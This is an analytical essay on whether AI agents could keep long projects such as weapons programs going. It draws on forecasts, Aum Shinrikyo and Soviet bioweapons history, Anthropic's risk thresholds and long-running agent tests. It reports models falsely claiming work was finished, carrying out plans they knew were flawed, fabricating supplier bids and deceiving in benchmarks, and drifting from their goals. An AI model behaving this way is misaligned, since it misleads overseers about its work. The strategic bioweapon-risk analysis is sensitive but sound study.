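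Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic could redact anything from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the details behind the conclusion about training compute. METR was free to say how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the rest. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes its judgement a little easier to trust.

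The study is better evidence that the trend will hold than that it will steepen. If the index and the logarithm of the horizon move together, as ability and log horizon did in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, then doubling the rate of progress on the index should roughly halve the horizon's doubling time. The published horizons show no such change. They rose from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September, or one doubling every four months, which is if anything slightly slower than in 2025. The wide intervals could hide an acceleration, and Astra comes from a different company. But Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate.

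### What forecasters made of it

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only even odds of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

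They reached the 2027 date by several routes.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match METR's estimates for AI's contribution | February 2027 (median) |

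None of these methods uses the time horizon directly, so they provide some check on it, but much less of a check on one another. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them most, and the second method also relies on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or its index exaggerates progress, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason. The group also could not determine why its previous model had failed so badly, which is a reason to be less confident in the new dates.

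Research projects at AI companies can last for months, so a superhuman AI researcher that could replace the people who run them would have to keep to a plan, notice failed experiments and change course, at least for work on a computer. Such an agent would be hard to reconcile with the claim that compounding errors will make any long project an agent attempts fail, though it would not show that an agent could manage laboratory work.

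In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat the fastest scenario as the default. He notes that when growth is exponential, small changes in how fast it accelerates can move the date a lot. But he differs from the AI Futures group by only a year or two. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to reach the end of 2028 without something close to a superhuman AI researcher.

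## The view that other obstacles stopped human groups and would stop agents

Several human groups worked on weapons for years, with money and trained staff, and most still failed. People who take this history as their guide conclude that the ability to keep a research project going for months was not the main limit for human groups and would not be for agents.

Events since the 1990s have supported the skeptics more than the people who raised the alarm. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), finds that terrorists have since made only crude weapons that killed few people. Even Islamic State, which had about 30,000 fighters and could tax a population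 larger than New York City's, produced only weak chemical weapons.

A record like that could mean such programs are very hard, or that few groups attempt them. According to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, most terrorist groups have shown little interest in biological weapons that kill on a large scale and prefer guns and bombs because those work. The groups that did try are therefore much better evidence of how hard such programs are than the many that didn't.

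### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and came to believe that it should hasten the apocalypse. Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) interviewed and corresponded with its former leaders for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the study. Philipp Bleek, who worked on its early stages, summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. He calls Aum's biological program the most extensive yet discovered among non-state groups.

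Some of those former leaders were in prison or on death row, and they were recalling events more than a decade old. An earlier article, *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (1999), called the accounts then in circulation a case of "serial propagation of misinformation". The dates and motives below are therefore less certain than the outcome.

Aum had ample resources. Bleek puts its membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995, with about two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries. Bergen says followers donated hundreds of millions of dollars, and Aum spent millions on its unconventional weapons. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the crimes. Ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what the sites were for.

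| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 1990 | After a humiliating election defeat, Aum sets up biological laboratories and tries to use their product almost at once. Nobody falls ill. |
| Autumn 1990 | Police arrest three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum expects a raid and dismantles its biological and chemical facilities. |
| 1992 | Aum restarts its biological work, aiming at a different weapon. |
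| 1993 | The new weapon fails. Aum returns to the one it tried in 1990, which fails again, and makes a nerve agent in secret. |
| March 1995 | A nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway kills 13 people. Police raids and arrests follow. |

The biological work probably took between one and a half and two and a half years of this period, with a long gap in the middle. The gap may have been shorter than the table suggests, because the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* lists the group building secret laboratories from 1991 onwards. The chemical work lasted about four and a half years, also with an interruption. It began alongside the biological work and eventually replaced it.

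The biological program caused no known human casualties. Bleek thinks several obstacles would each have been enough to stop it, so a group that got past one would almost certainly have failed at the next. The chemical program killed people on more than one occasion, but far fewer than the group intended, since it hoped to start the apocalypse. Shoko Asahara, the cult's leader, came to suspect that American warnings about biological weapons were meant to trick groups like his into wasting time.

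### Skill, materials and secrecy

Aum lacked, among other things, tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. Its lead biologist had studied veterinary medicine and virology, which gave him little practice in the work Aum wanted from him. When presenting the study, Danzig said such work needs a "hands-on feel", according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought people with the right training could rely more on written instructions in chemistry, which may help explain why Aum's chemical program got further.

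In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued from past state and terrorist programs that a group can gather all the relevant information and expertise and still fail. She developed the argument in a 2014 book with the same main title. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews the book and includes her reply. People could in principle put some tacit knowledge into words, but they usually notice its importance only when they work side by side. Other skills can't be put into words at all, and a newcomer learns them only through long collaboration.

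One example in the book is a controversial influenza experiment that took up eight pages in a journal but required ten years of preparation and four years of research. Another comes from the US nuclear weapons complex, which struggled in the early 2000s to reproduce a material for missile warheads because many of its specialists had retired. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former Soviet facility in Kazakhstan, likewise concluded that money, recipes and equipment were not enough without the staff's accumulated experience.

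An AI agent might supply much of the knowledge that people can put into words. CSIS notes that advanced models increasingly outperform trained experts on narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. An agent could ask a worker what went wrong and suggest what to change. But the worker would still have to carry out the procedure, and may never have done so before. Laboratory trials of AI help can test how far coaching can replace practice.

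Access to materials was probably an even more basic problem. Bleek thinks both lines of biological work most likely failed because Aum never had suitable material to start with. The group could afford to buy it but avoided legitimate suppliers, apparently because it feared that investigators would trace a purchase to it after an attack.

That fear is an example of how the need to stay hidden damages a program long before anyone discovers it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge inside a program, because it keeps people from talking to and learning from one another. It also discourages testing, since experiments expose a group to surveillance. By the earlier calculation, long gaps between tests can multiply the work a program needs. A group that tests rarely for fear of discovery therefore has more work to do, and so would an agent working for it.

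Detection was much less reliable than Aum feared. When police arrested the three leaders in 1990, they did not know that the group was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. In 1993 neighbours complained about one of Aum's biological attempts and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The Soviet Union hid a far larger program. According to the Arms Control Association's review of the book, outsiders knew very little about it between 1972 and 1989, when the first of its scientists defected. Secrecy seems to have been a serious obstacle mainly because of the steps groups took to preserve it.

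### Why repeated attempts might not help

This view has to assume that several obstacles are each likely to stop a program. If a program must overcome four obstacles and has a 30% chance of getting past each, it succeeds with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Removing one obstacle entirely would raise the chance only to 2.7%, which fits Bleek's impression that solving any single problem would not have saved Aum's program.

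If the group can make five independent attempts at each obstacle, its chance of getting past any one of them rises to 83%, and its chance of overcoming all four rises to 48%. A persistent agent with enough time and money would then be very dangerous, even if it were no better than Aum at any single attempt. The claim that persistence would change little therefore depends on at least one obstacle defeating every attempt for the same reason, not just on the obstacles being hard.

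Aum's record offers some support for that view. Aum tried making more of its product and changing how it used it, but neither could have helped if it never had suitable material. Similarly, when METR ran AI agents repeatedly on software tasks, an agent often failed a given task every time. But an obstacle that stops one group every time may not stop another. A trained specialist with legitimate laboratory access might start with both the skill and the material that Aum never obtained.

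### How management shaped the Soviet program

The Soviet program had everything Aum had and far more, including a strong scientific tradition. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, drawing partly on interviews with former participants, found that its results fell well short of what the investment would suggest. The program started about 20 years before the American one, but by the 1960s the two had achieved similar results. After signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union continued the program in secret for another two decades. It greatly expanded the staff, facilities and budget, yet failed to develop the new generation of weapons it wanted.

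She blames the way the state ran the program. Party officials and the KGB interfered in scientific decisions, and planners put facilities far apart and split projects between them. Staff concentrated on following approved procedures and sometimes faked results. When one facility made an advance, the others often did not benefit. Most progress came where a director or a sympathetic politician protected the scientists from all this.

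The American program failed for different reasons. It had more scientific freedom, but it had low priority, was repeatedly reorganised and had nobody to keep politicians committed to it, so projects stopped and started. When it ended in 1969, after almost three decades, it could research, produce and test weapons but had not made one that met the military's needs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats continuity and stability of work as conditions for success. Her history is therefore weaker evidence against the importance of persistence than it first appears, because a state can fund a program for decades while the work inside it is repeatedly interrupted.

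Jacques Hymans, who studies nuclear proliferation, objects in the roundtable that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book does not say clearly what would count as success. Armies wanted weapons that they could aim, predict and use near their own troops, while a group bent on killing civilians might settle for much less. He argues that a 1979 accident at a Soviet facility might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing the other way. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that an accidental release of an unfinished product is not a weapon. She defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and says that the American and Soviet programs met that standard but those of Iraq, South Africa and Aum did not.

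Her definition is reasonable, but it makes her cases weak evidence that persistence matters little. The two programs that succeeded by this standard also had the most time. They had much more money, staff and scientific experience too, so five cases can't show which advantage mattered most. Still, the Soviet case suggests that a large enough program can eventually overcome terrible management, so it would be misleading to describe it simply as a persistent program that failed.

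### Was Aum persistent?

Aum's record can also be read in almost the opposite way, as that of a group that failed largely because it was bad at persisting. It dropped one biological weapon for another and then went back to the first. It started using its product within months of setting up laboratories, although its own tests had shown no effect. Its members looked into earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, and bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium. Bleek writes that its efforts to acquire weapons showed short attention spans and little regard for technical difficulty. He blames its failure about as much on bungling as on the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups might be more competent.

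Aum kept going through five years of failures, and Bleek credits it with attempts at correction. But persistence also requires recovering from errors, and there is little sign that Aum ever worked out why its biological weapons failed. Its clearest recovery was to rely more on chemical weapons, which did kill people.

This reading seems to describe Aum correctly, but better persistence would not necessarily have produced a biological weapon. A more careful group would have taken the failed tests seriously and discovered much earlier that it probably had the wrong material. It would then have had to get the right material without attracting attention, and more patience might not have solved that problem.

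The same distinction helps in judging which of the past failures an AI agent would repeat, if it never tired and kept good records.

| Failure | Would the agent avoid it? |
|---|---|
| Aum chased exotic projects and dropped them | Probably, if it kept to its goal and the group's leaders let it |
| Aum shut down its facilities after the 1990 arrests | Partly. Its records could survive, but people would still have to stop and rebuild |
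| Aum used a product that had failed its own tests | Not reliably. Mythos 5 sometimes carried out plans it had identified as flawed |
| Soviet staff faked results | Not reliably. An agent need not fear its managers, but Mythos 5.1 exaggerated how complete its work was |
| Advances at one Soviet facility did not reach others | Mostly, for anything that people can write down |
| Aum's lead biologist lacked relevant practice | Partly. The agent could offer advice, but not practised hands |
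| Aum probably never had suitable material | No, though it might notice the problem sooner |
| Fear of exposure limited what Aum could buy | No |

An agent would help most with distraction and lost knowledge, which wasted years, and least with the obstacles that probably decided the outcome of Aum's biological program. For a group in Aum's position, an agent might mostly lead to the same failure sooner and at lower cost. A group that already had skilled people and suitable material would gain much more, because poor organisation might be its only remaining obstacle.

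Using agents could make a weapons program easier or harder to hide. An agent that replaced ten recruits would leave fewer people who could defect or talk to the police, but if it ran on a commercial service, the company providing it might notice the work, as Anthropic did with the Houthi-linked group. CSIS thinks AI may let small groups do work that once needed larger organisations, though it doubts AI can replace the trust, money and practical experience that advanced operations require.

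The small number of cases limits how much confidence this history deserves. Bleek knew of only two non-state attempts to make and spread biological weapons of this kind, Aum's and the letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Neither caused mass casualties. But even if each attempt had a one-in-three chance of causing them, there would be a 44% chance that neither did. The state programs show more about what goes wrong, but their size and aims make them a poor guide to how often a small group would succeed.

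### How long such programs take

These cases show roughly how long an agent would have to sustain a program. The estimates below again assume a 2,000-hour working year, and the last column gives the upper limit on a single chain of dependent steps.

| Case | Duration | Full-time workers | Total labour | Longest possible chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 months | 3 | 3,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
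| Middle | 2 years | 10 | 40,000 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Long | 5 years | 20 | 200,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

The middle case is loosely based on the period from 1993, when Aum was making its nerve agent, to the subway attack. The long case runs from the first laboratories in 1990 to the police raids. The short case is faster than any program described here and represents a competent team that makes none of Aum's detours. The cases exclude state programs, which lasted for decades, because those programs built whole industries and tried to meet the needs of armies.

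All of these figures are very uncertain, especially the staff numbers. Aum's dozen or so insiders ran a religious movement as well as a weapons program, and an unknown number of ordinary members did production work. The durations show how long groups kept trying, not how long success takes. Aum's biological program might have needed many more years, or might never have worked. A team that already had the skill and materials might need less time than the short case allows.

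## The view that people can supply the persistence themselves

The estimates above are for an agent that has to work for the whole length of the program. If a person remembers the goal, keeps the records and restarts the agent after each failure, the agent needs a horizon only as long as its longest task.

As a rough calculation, suppose someone divides 1,000 hours of dependent work into 25 pieces of one work week each, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each piece. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon implies about that success rate on software tasks. Working alone, the agent would complete all 25 pieces about once in 34 million tries. If a person recognised every failure and had the agent try that piece again, it would finish the program after an average of 50 attempts at single pieces.

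Fifty is probably too few, because METR found that agents often fail a given task on every attempt. The person would have to do some pieces by hand or find another way to divide them. But the agent is no more capable in the second case, and almost all of the difference comes from the person.

The view holds only if the group runs projects better than Aum did. That is not a demanding requirement, since universities and companies routinely keep research going for years.

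### What Anthropic's thresholds measure

Anthropic assumes people of this kind in both of its weapons thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but finds that it "does not seem close" to replacing the company's own research scientists and engineers. Anthropic was not fully confident that the model had crossed CB-1, but applied the protections because the model gave specific, usable information that could save even experts substantial time.

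Anthropic's threshold for automated research lists weapons development among the fields of concern. The company judged that Mythos 5 did not meet that threshold, but its tests were about AI research. Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that in November 2026 the company determined it had met the AI research threshold, because of the progress it expects from future models. That determination provides little evidence about whether an agent could run a weapons program alone.

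Anthropic's revised wording of CB-2 focuses less on help and more on replacement. According to The Next Web, the old version covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and Anthropic thinks its models may already give them significant uplift without meeting the new version. If people can supply the persistence, the old wording described the danger better, because a team that can run its own program may need only help.

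The evidence behind the CB-2 decisions also comes largely from people working with the model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. This makes the decisions slow and hard to repeat, but it is an advantage here because what matters is how well the people and the model perform together.

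### The tabletop exercise

Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might replace specialists came from an exercise it ran with Frontier Design, an outside tester. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the subject of the exercise, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans.

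Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that access to the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI tools, with an average of 72.5.

At eight hours a day, that average is 580 hours, or more than half of one person's work over six months. Each pair spent 32 hours of its own time. The model had to stay coherent for far less than 580 hours, because two people decided throughout what to ask and what to keep.

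With only six pairs, the result doesn't show that generalists with a model are better than specialists with one. If all the pairs had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by luck one time in five. The result is better evidence that the specialists had no large advantage. If a specialist pair would normally beat a generalist pair three times in four, generalists would take the top two places less than 5% of the time under a simple model of rankings.

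No pairs worked without the model, so it isn't clear that the specialists would have won without it. The generalists might also have had better partners, since the other member of each pair was there to get the most out of the model. Most importantly, nobody carried out the plans the pairs wrote. A plan that graders rate highly can still fail in its first week, and 16 hours of planning can't show whether two people would keep a project going through months of failed experiments.

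Newer exercises had less striking results. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and again concluded that the model did not cross CB-2. Mowshowitz quotes the results of two 16-hour exercises on other subjects. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one overall came from a team of experts.

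Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5, yet 15 days is only about a fifth of the average for the Mythos 5 plans. The subjects were different, so Mythos 5.2 is not necessarily less useful. The estimates seem to depend at least as much on the problem and the graders as on the model, so the 40 to 95 days should not be treated as a measure of what Mythos 5 adds in general.

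### Scientists who already work this way

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which describes the Houthi-linked group, also covers five cases of biology research that could support weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a company representative says that Anthropic does not know "if the research was meant to be weaponised". The cases still show how people with long research projects use a model.

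| Who used Claude | For how long | What Anthropic concluded |
|---|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some linked to military institutions | At least several weeks, with a short break after a ban in May 2026 | The research had gone beyond the funding proposal that first drew its attention |
| One researcher at a credible institution outside the US | Several weeks and thousands of messages | The research was at a very early stage, and Claude's help was limited and mainly clerical |
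| A reseller's customer, writing for a state-associated laboratory | About an hour | Claude drafted a whole grant application for work with both beneficial and harmful uses |
| A researcher in a state-supported program | Not stated | The stated goal was medical, but the results could serve either purpose |
| A researcher in a national program | Long enough to write quarterly progress reports | The researcher presented the work as largely medical but had Claude keep parts of the reports vague |

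In the cases that lasted, people plainly supplied the continuity. When Anthropic retired the model that the second researcher was using, the researcher switched to another. The platform's operator regained access within days of the ban. Either event would probably have stopped an agent running a program alone on a commercial service. People can recover from losing the agent itself, which the agent could not do however persistent it became.

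People in the Houthi-linked group also kept their program going themselves, spreading the work over many sessions so that no single session contained the whole program. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had also built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude. Even in the cyberattacks the report describes, where agents did much of the work, people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

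The cases are weaker evidence about how much a capable model adds to a group that is already persistent. None of the five cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. Safeguards had limited the second researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the public version of Mythos 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, so real users often get less help than the participants in Anthropic's exercises.

Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable. In 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. All five biology cases involved working scientists with institutional support, so they are not evidence about whether a novice could keep such a project going.

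### Someone has to notice the errors

A person can easily restart an agent after an obvious failure. But Mythos 5 presented guesses as confidently as facts and sometimes carried out plans it had identified as flawed, so many of its failures would look like successes. A supervisor who can't tell the difference will accept the bad results along with the good ones. People who doubt the view therefore argue that the program would still be limited by how much the supervisor knows and how long they are willing to keep checking.

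The system card for Mythos 5 contains an example from software. In a sample of 886 everyday uses by its own staff, Anthropic found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. One engineer had asked it to watch a new software release. It reported no problems because it had looked for only one kind of error, and it later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. It also blamed the release for an alert that had gone off before the release began. The engineer caught this because the alert seemed odd for that kind of incident, but someone new to the system would have had no reason to think so.

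The earlier calculation can include a supervisor who misses some errors. If the agent gets a piece of work right with probability q, and the supervisor spots and sends back a share c of the bad pieces, then a piece the supervisor accepts is right with probability q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − c)). The table gives the chance that all 25 pieces of the program are right.

| Share of bad pieces the person spots | Agent gets 50% of pieces right | Agent gets 90% of pieces right |
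|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 34 million | 7% |
| 50% | 0.004% | 26% |
| 90% | 9% | 76% |
| 99% | 78% | 97% |

With the weaker agent, the result depends almost entirely on the person checking its work. Even with an impressive reviewer who catches nine bad pieces in ten, the program would probably still contain a hidden error. If each check takes ten hours, that reviewer would also spend about 450 hours checking, almost half the time a skilled person would need to do the work.

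The better agent needs a much less skilled supervisor, so the reply becomes weaker as models improve. The remaining errors may become harder to spot, but this would cancel out the improvement only if the person missed nearly all of them. There is some sign of such errors. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Mythos 5.2 shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that is only superficially relevant. But if an agent improves from 50% to 90% while the share of its errors that the person catches falls from nine in ten to half, the chance of a sound program still rises from 9% to 26%.

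The calculation overstates what a supervisor can do, because it assumes that someone who looks hard enough can see that a piece of the work is wrong. In a weapons program, some mistakes would appear only in a practical test months later, and until then an expert might be no better than the agent at finding them.

### A novice, an expert and a team

A novice can keep track of the goal, keep the notes and restart the agent, but would struggle to notice its errors. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them. The participants in the chemistry trial had doctorates in chemistry, though Anthropic counted them as non-experts. Those with the model did significantly better than those with only the internet, and Anthropic took this to show that even non-experts benefit. Laboratory trials with real novices are a better test of what a beginner could do.

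Many security specialists nevertheless worry most about people with less skill. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 people who work on national security. In it, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the chief threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states. In Anthropic's exercises, general microbiologists using Mythos 5 produced plans as good as those of plant-disease specialists. This supports only a narrower version of the concern, because the microbiologists were already trained scientists.

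An expert working alone is much better placed to catch the model's mistakes, but only in their own field. A weapons program needs several fields, and a biologist who would spot a biology mistake at once may have to trust the model's engineering. The expert would probably need the model most in these unfamiliar fields, where they are least able to check its work. Scientific training should still help, because someone who has run experiments knows to test a surprising claim before relying on it.

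A competent team that lacks one or two specialists probably has the most to gain. Its members can check one another's fields and take over the work when someone leaves, and they need almost no persistence from the agent. Such a team would still need materials and people with hands-on experience, and each extra member might reveal the plan. The exercises may also be a poor guide to when a model becomes good enough for such a team. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the model's remaining faults, and he isn't convinced that Anthropic's methods would detect this in advance. Participants in the exercises had 16 hours to find a way around them, while a real team could spend months learning where the model goes wrong.

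## Whether agents hold to a plan over days and weeks

People have to keep a long program going only if the agent can't do so itself. Those who think compounding errors rule out an agent-run program expect an agent that works well in its first week to be unreliable by its tenth. Others expect this limit to lift, and think an agent that can keep its notes in order and recover from small mistakes could continue more or less indefinitely.

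The formula p^n can't distinguish between them, because it assumes accuracy never changes. Better evidence comes from research on how agents stop following a plan, and from the few cases in which companies have kept agents running for weeks or months.

### How agents lose the plan

A language model writes by continuing the text in front of it, including its own earlier output. If that output contains mistakes, the most likely continuation may contain more of them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

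All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when answering without reasoning first, even the best of them had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. That implies an average accuracy of no more than about 95.5% per turn.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers and varied how many of the replacements were wrong. Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered it further, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models lost almost no accuracy from length, at least up to 100 turns, but still showed self-conditioning.

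Self-conditioning matters for programs that can survive some errors. It can't change the chance of a perfect run, because the history contains no mistakes until the agent makes its first one. Suppose an agent gets a fraction *a* of steps wrong when its history is clean, and its error rate rises by *b* times the fraction of past steps that were wrong. Over a long run, the fraction of wrong steps, *f*, settles where *f* = *a* + *bf*, so *f* = *a* / (1 − *b*). If *a* is 1%, errors rise to 2% of steps when *b* is 0.5 and to 10% when *b* is 0.9.

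Correcting errors promptly would remove most of this effect. If the agent fixed nine of every ten errors as they happened, and a fixed step no longer misled it, the share of steps left wrong would be 0.11% even with a b of 0.9, compared with 0.10% with no self-conditioning. Self-conditioning is therefore a serious problem mainly when errors stay hidden for a long time, as they would in a program that can rarely test its work.

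Models trained to reason before they answer did much better. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. They suggest that training by reward steers such models toward the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The models also could not see their earlier reasoning when they began each turn. Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers at once with at least 80% success, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5's result implies about 99.99% accuracy per step, which is better than a 500-step program would need, but a step here is one lookup and one addition rather than two hours of skilled work.

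Today's leading models all reason in this way, so the simplest argument for decay is now much weaker. But reasoning may not fully prevent decay in a long program. The reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, so wrong ones had little chance to mislead them, whereas an agent running a program has to rely on its earlier work. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including simulated household chores and online shopping.

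Agents can also lose the plan when they shorten their records. The record of a months-long program would not fit in a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can attend to at once, so the harness has to summarise older material. Chen and colleagues explain that constraints are especially likely to disappear because a summary keeps what seems useful for the task, and a constraint such as a spending limit may have no bearing on the work until the day the agent breaks it. If each daily summary had a 98% chance of keeping a given constraint, its chance of surviving six months would be 3%. At 99.9% per day, it would be 84%. Storing constraints separately avoids this, but someone has to know in advance which ones to store.

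Goal drift is a change in what the agent is trying to achieve. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from falling accuracy, because an agent can carry out every step competently while pursuing the wrong goal. An agent told to build something that works might gradually shift to producing satisfactory progress reports instead, much as some staff in the Soviet program did.

Agents also report unfinished work as complete. On a single task, fixing this takes little more than a second attempt. In a program, the next stage depends on the missing work, and an agent that trusts its notes has no reason to check, because they record the work as done. Mythos 5 falsely reported work as finished or checked in about 2% of the everyday uses that Anthropic sampled. If the rate were the same for week-long pieces of work, a program of 25 pieces would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one false report.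 The rate could well be higher for longer pieces, because they have more parts that an agent could leave unfinished, though Mythos 5.1 made such claims less often than earlier models.

### A simulated year

Four long-running tests with published results bear on how much these faults matter in practice. None of them was both real and unattended.

| Test | Setting | Length | Human help during the run |
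|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 (vending machine business) | Simulated | One simulated year | None |
| Project Vend (office shop) | Real | Several months | Staff stocked shelves and got the agents out of trouble |
| Andon Market (street shop) | Real | Five months by September 2026 | Staff monitored the agent, prompted it and sometimes overruled it |
| Bun (translation of a large program) | Real | 11 days | One engineer monitored the work for most of the time |

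Andon Labs, a startup that tests whether AI can run businesses, published the original Vending-Bench in 2025. The benchmark has an agent order stock, set prices and try to make money from a simulated vending machine. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. According to Steel.dev, which catalogues agent benchmarks, agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. More memory probably would not have prevented these failures, because they had no clear link to the context window filling up and the agents could already store unlimited notes.

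Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of Vending-Bench that adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The agent starts with $500. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Claude Opus 5 topped the leaderboard in July 2026, with an average final balance of $11,182 over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

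The best agents can probably get through a simulated year, because an average that high would be hard to reach if most runs collapsed. It is less clear how often they fail, since five runs that each ended near $11,000 would give the same average as four that ended near $14,000 and one that ended with nothing. Even if one run in five derailed on average, a set of five would contain no derailment about a third of the time.

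A simulated year also involves much less than a year of work, because the simulation skips the waiting. According to TechFeed, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day. If a person needed two minutes for each message, the year would take 100 to 200 hours. That is longer than GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon but much shorter than the 1,000 hours estimated above for the shortest program.

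The final balance also depends on more than coherence. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor while behaving more honestly, and that several earlier Claude models had used deception to try to raise their balance. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from how ruthless they are rather than how well they keep track of the business. TechRepublic attributes the $11,182 to a version in which agents compete, but TechFeed gives a separate figure of about $7,000 for Opus 5 in that version.

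### Months in real shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that Claude models ran in the company's San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs. In the first phase, the agent lost money and once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, improved the agent's tools and added a second agent as its manager. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

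In the second phase, the agents also drifted from their goals. The shopkeeper and its manager sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", which Anthropic eventually stopped with firmer prompts. The manager was a poor check on the shopkeeper because both ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Requiring the shopkeeper to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them worked better.

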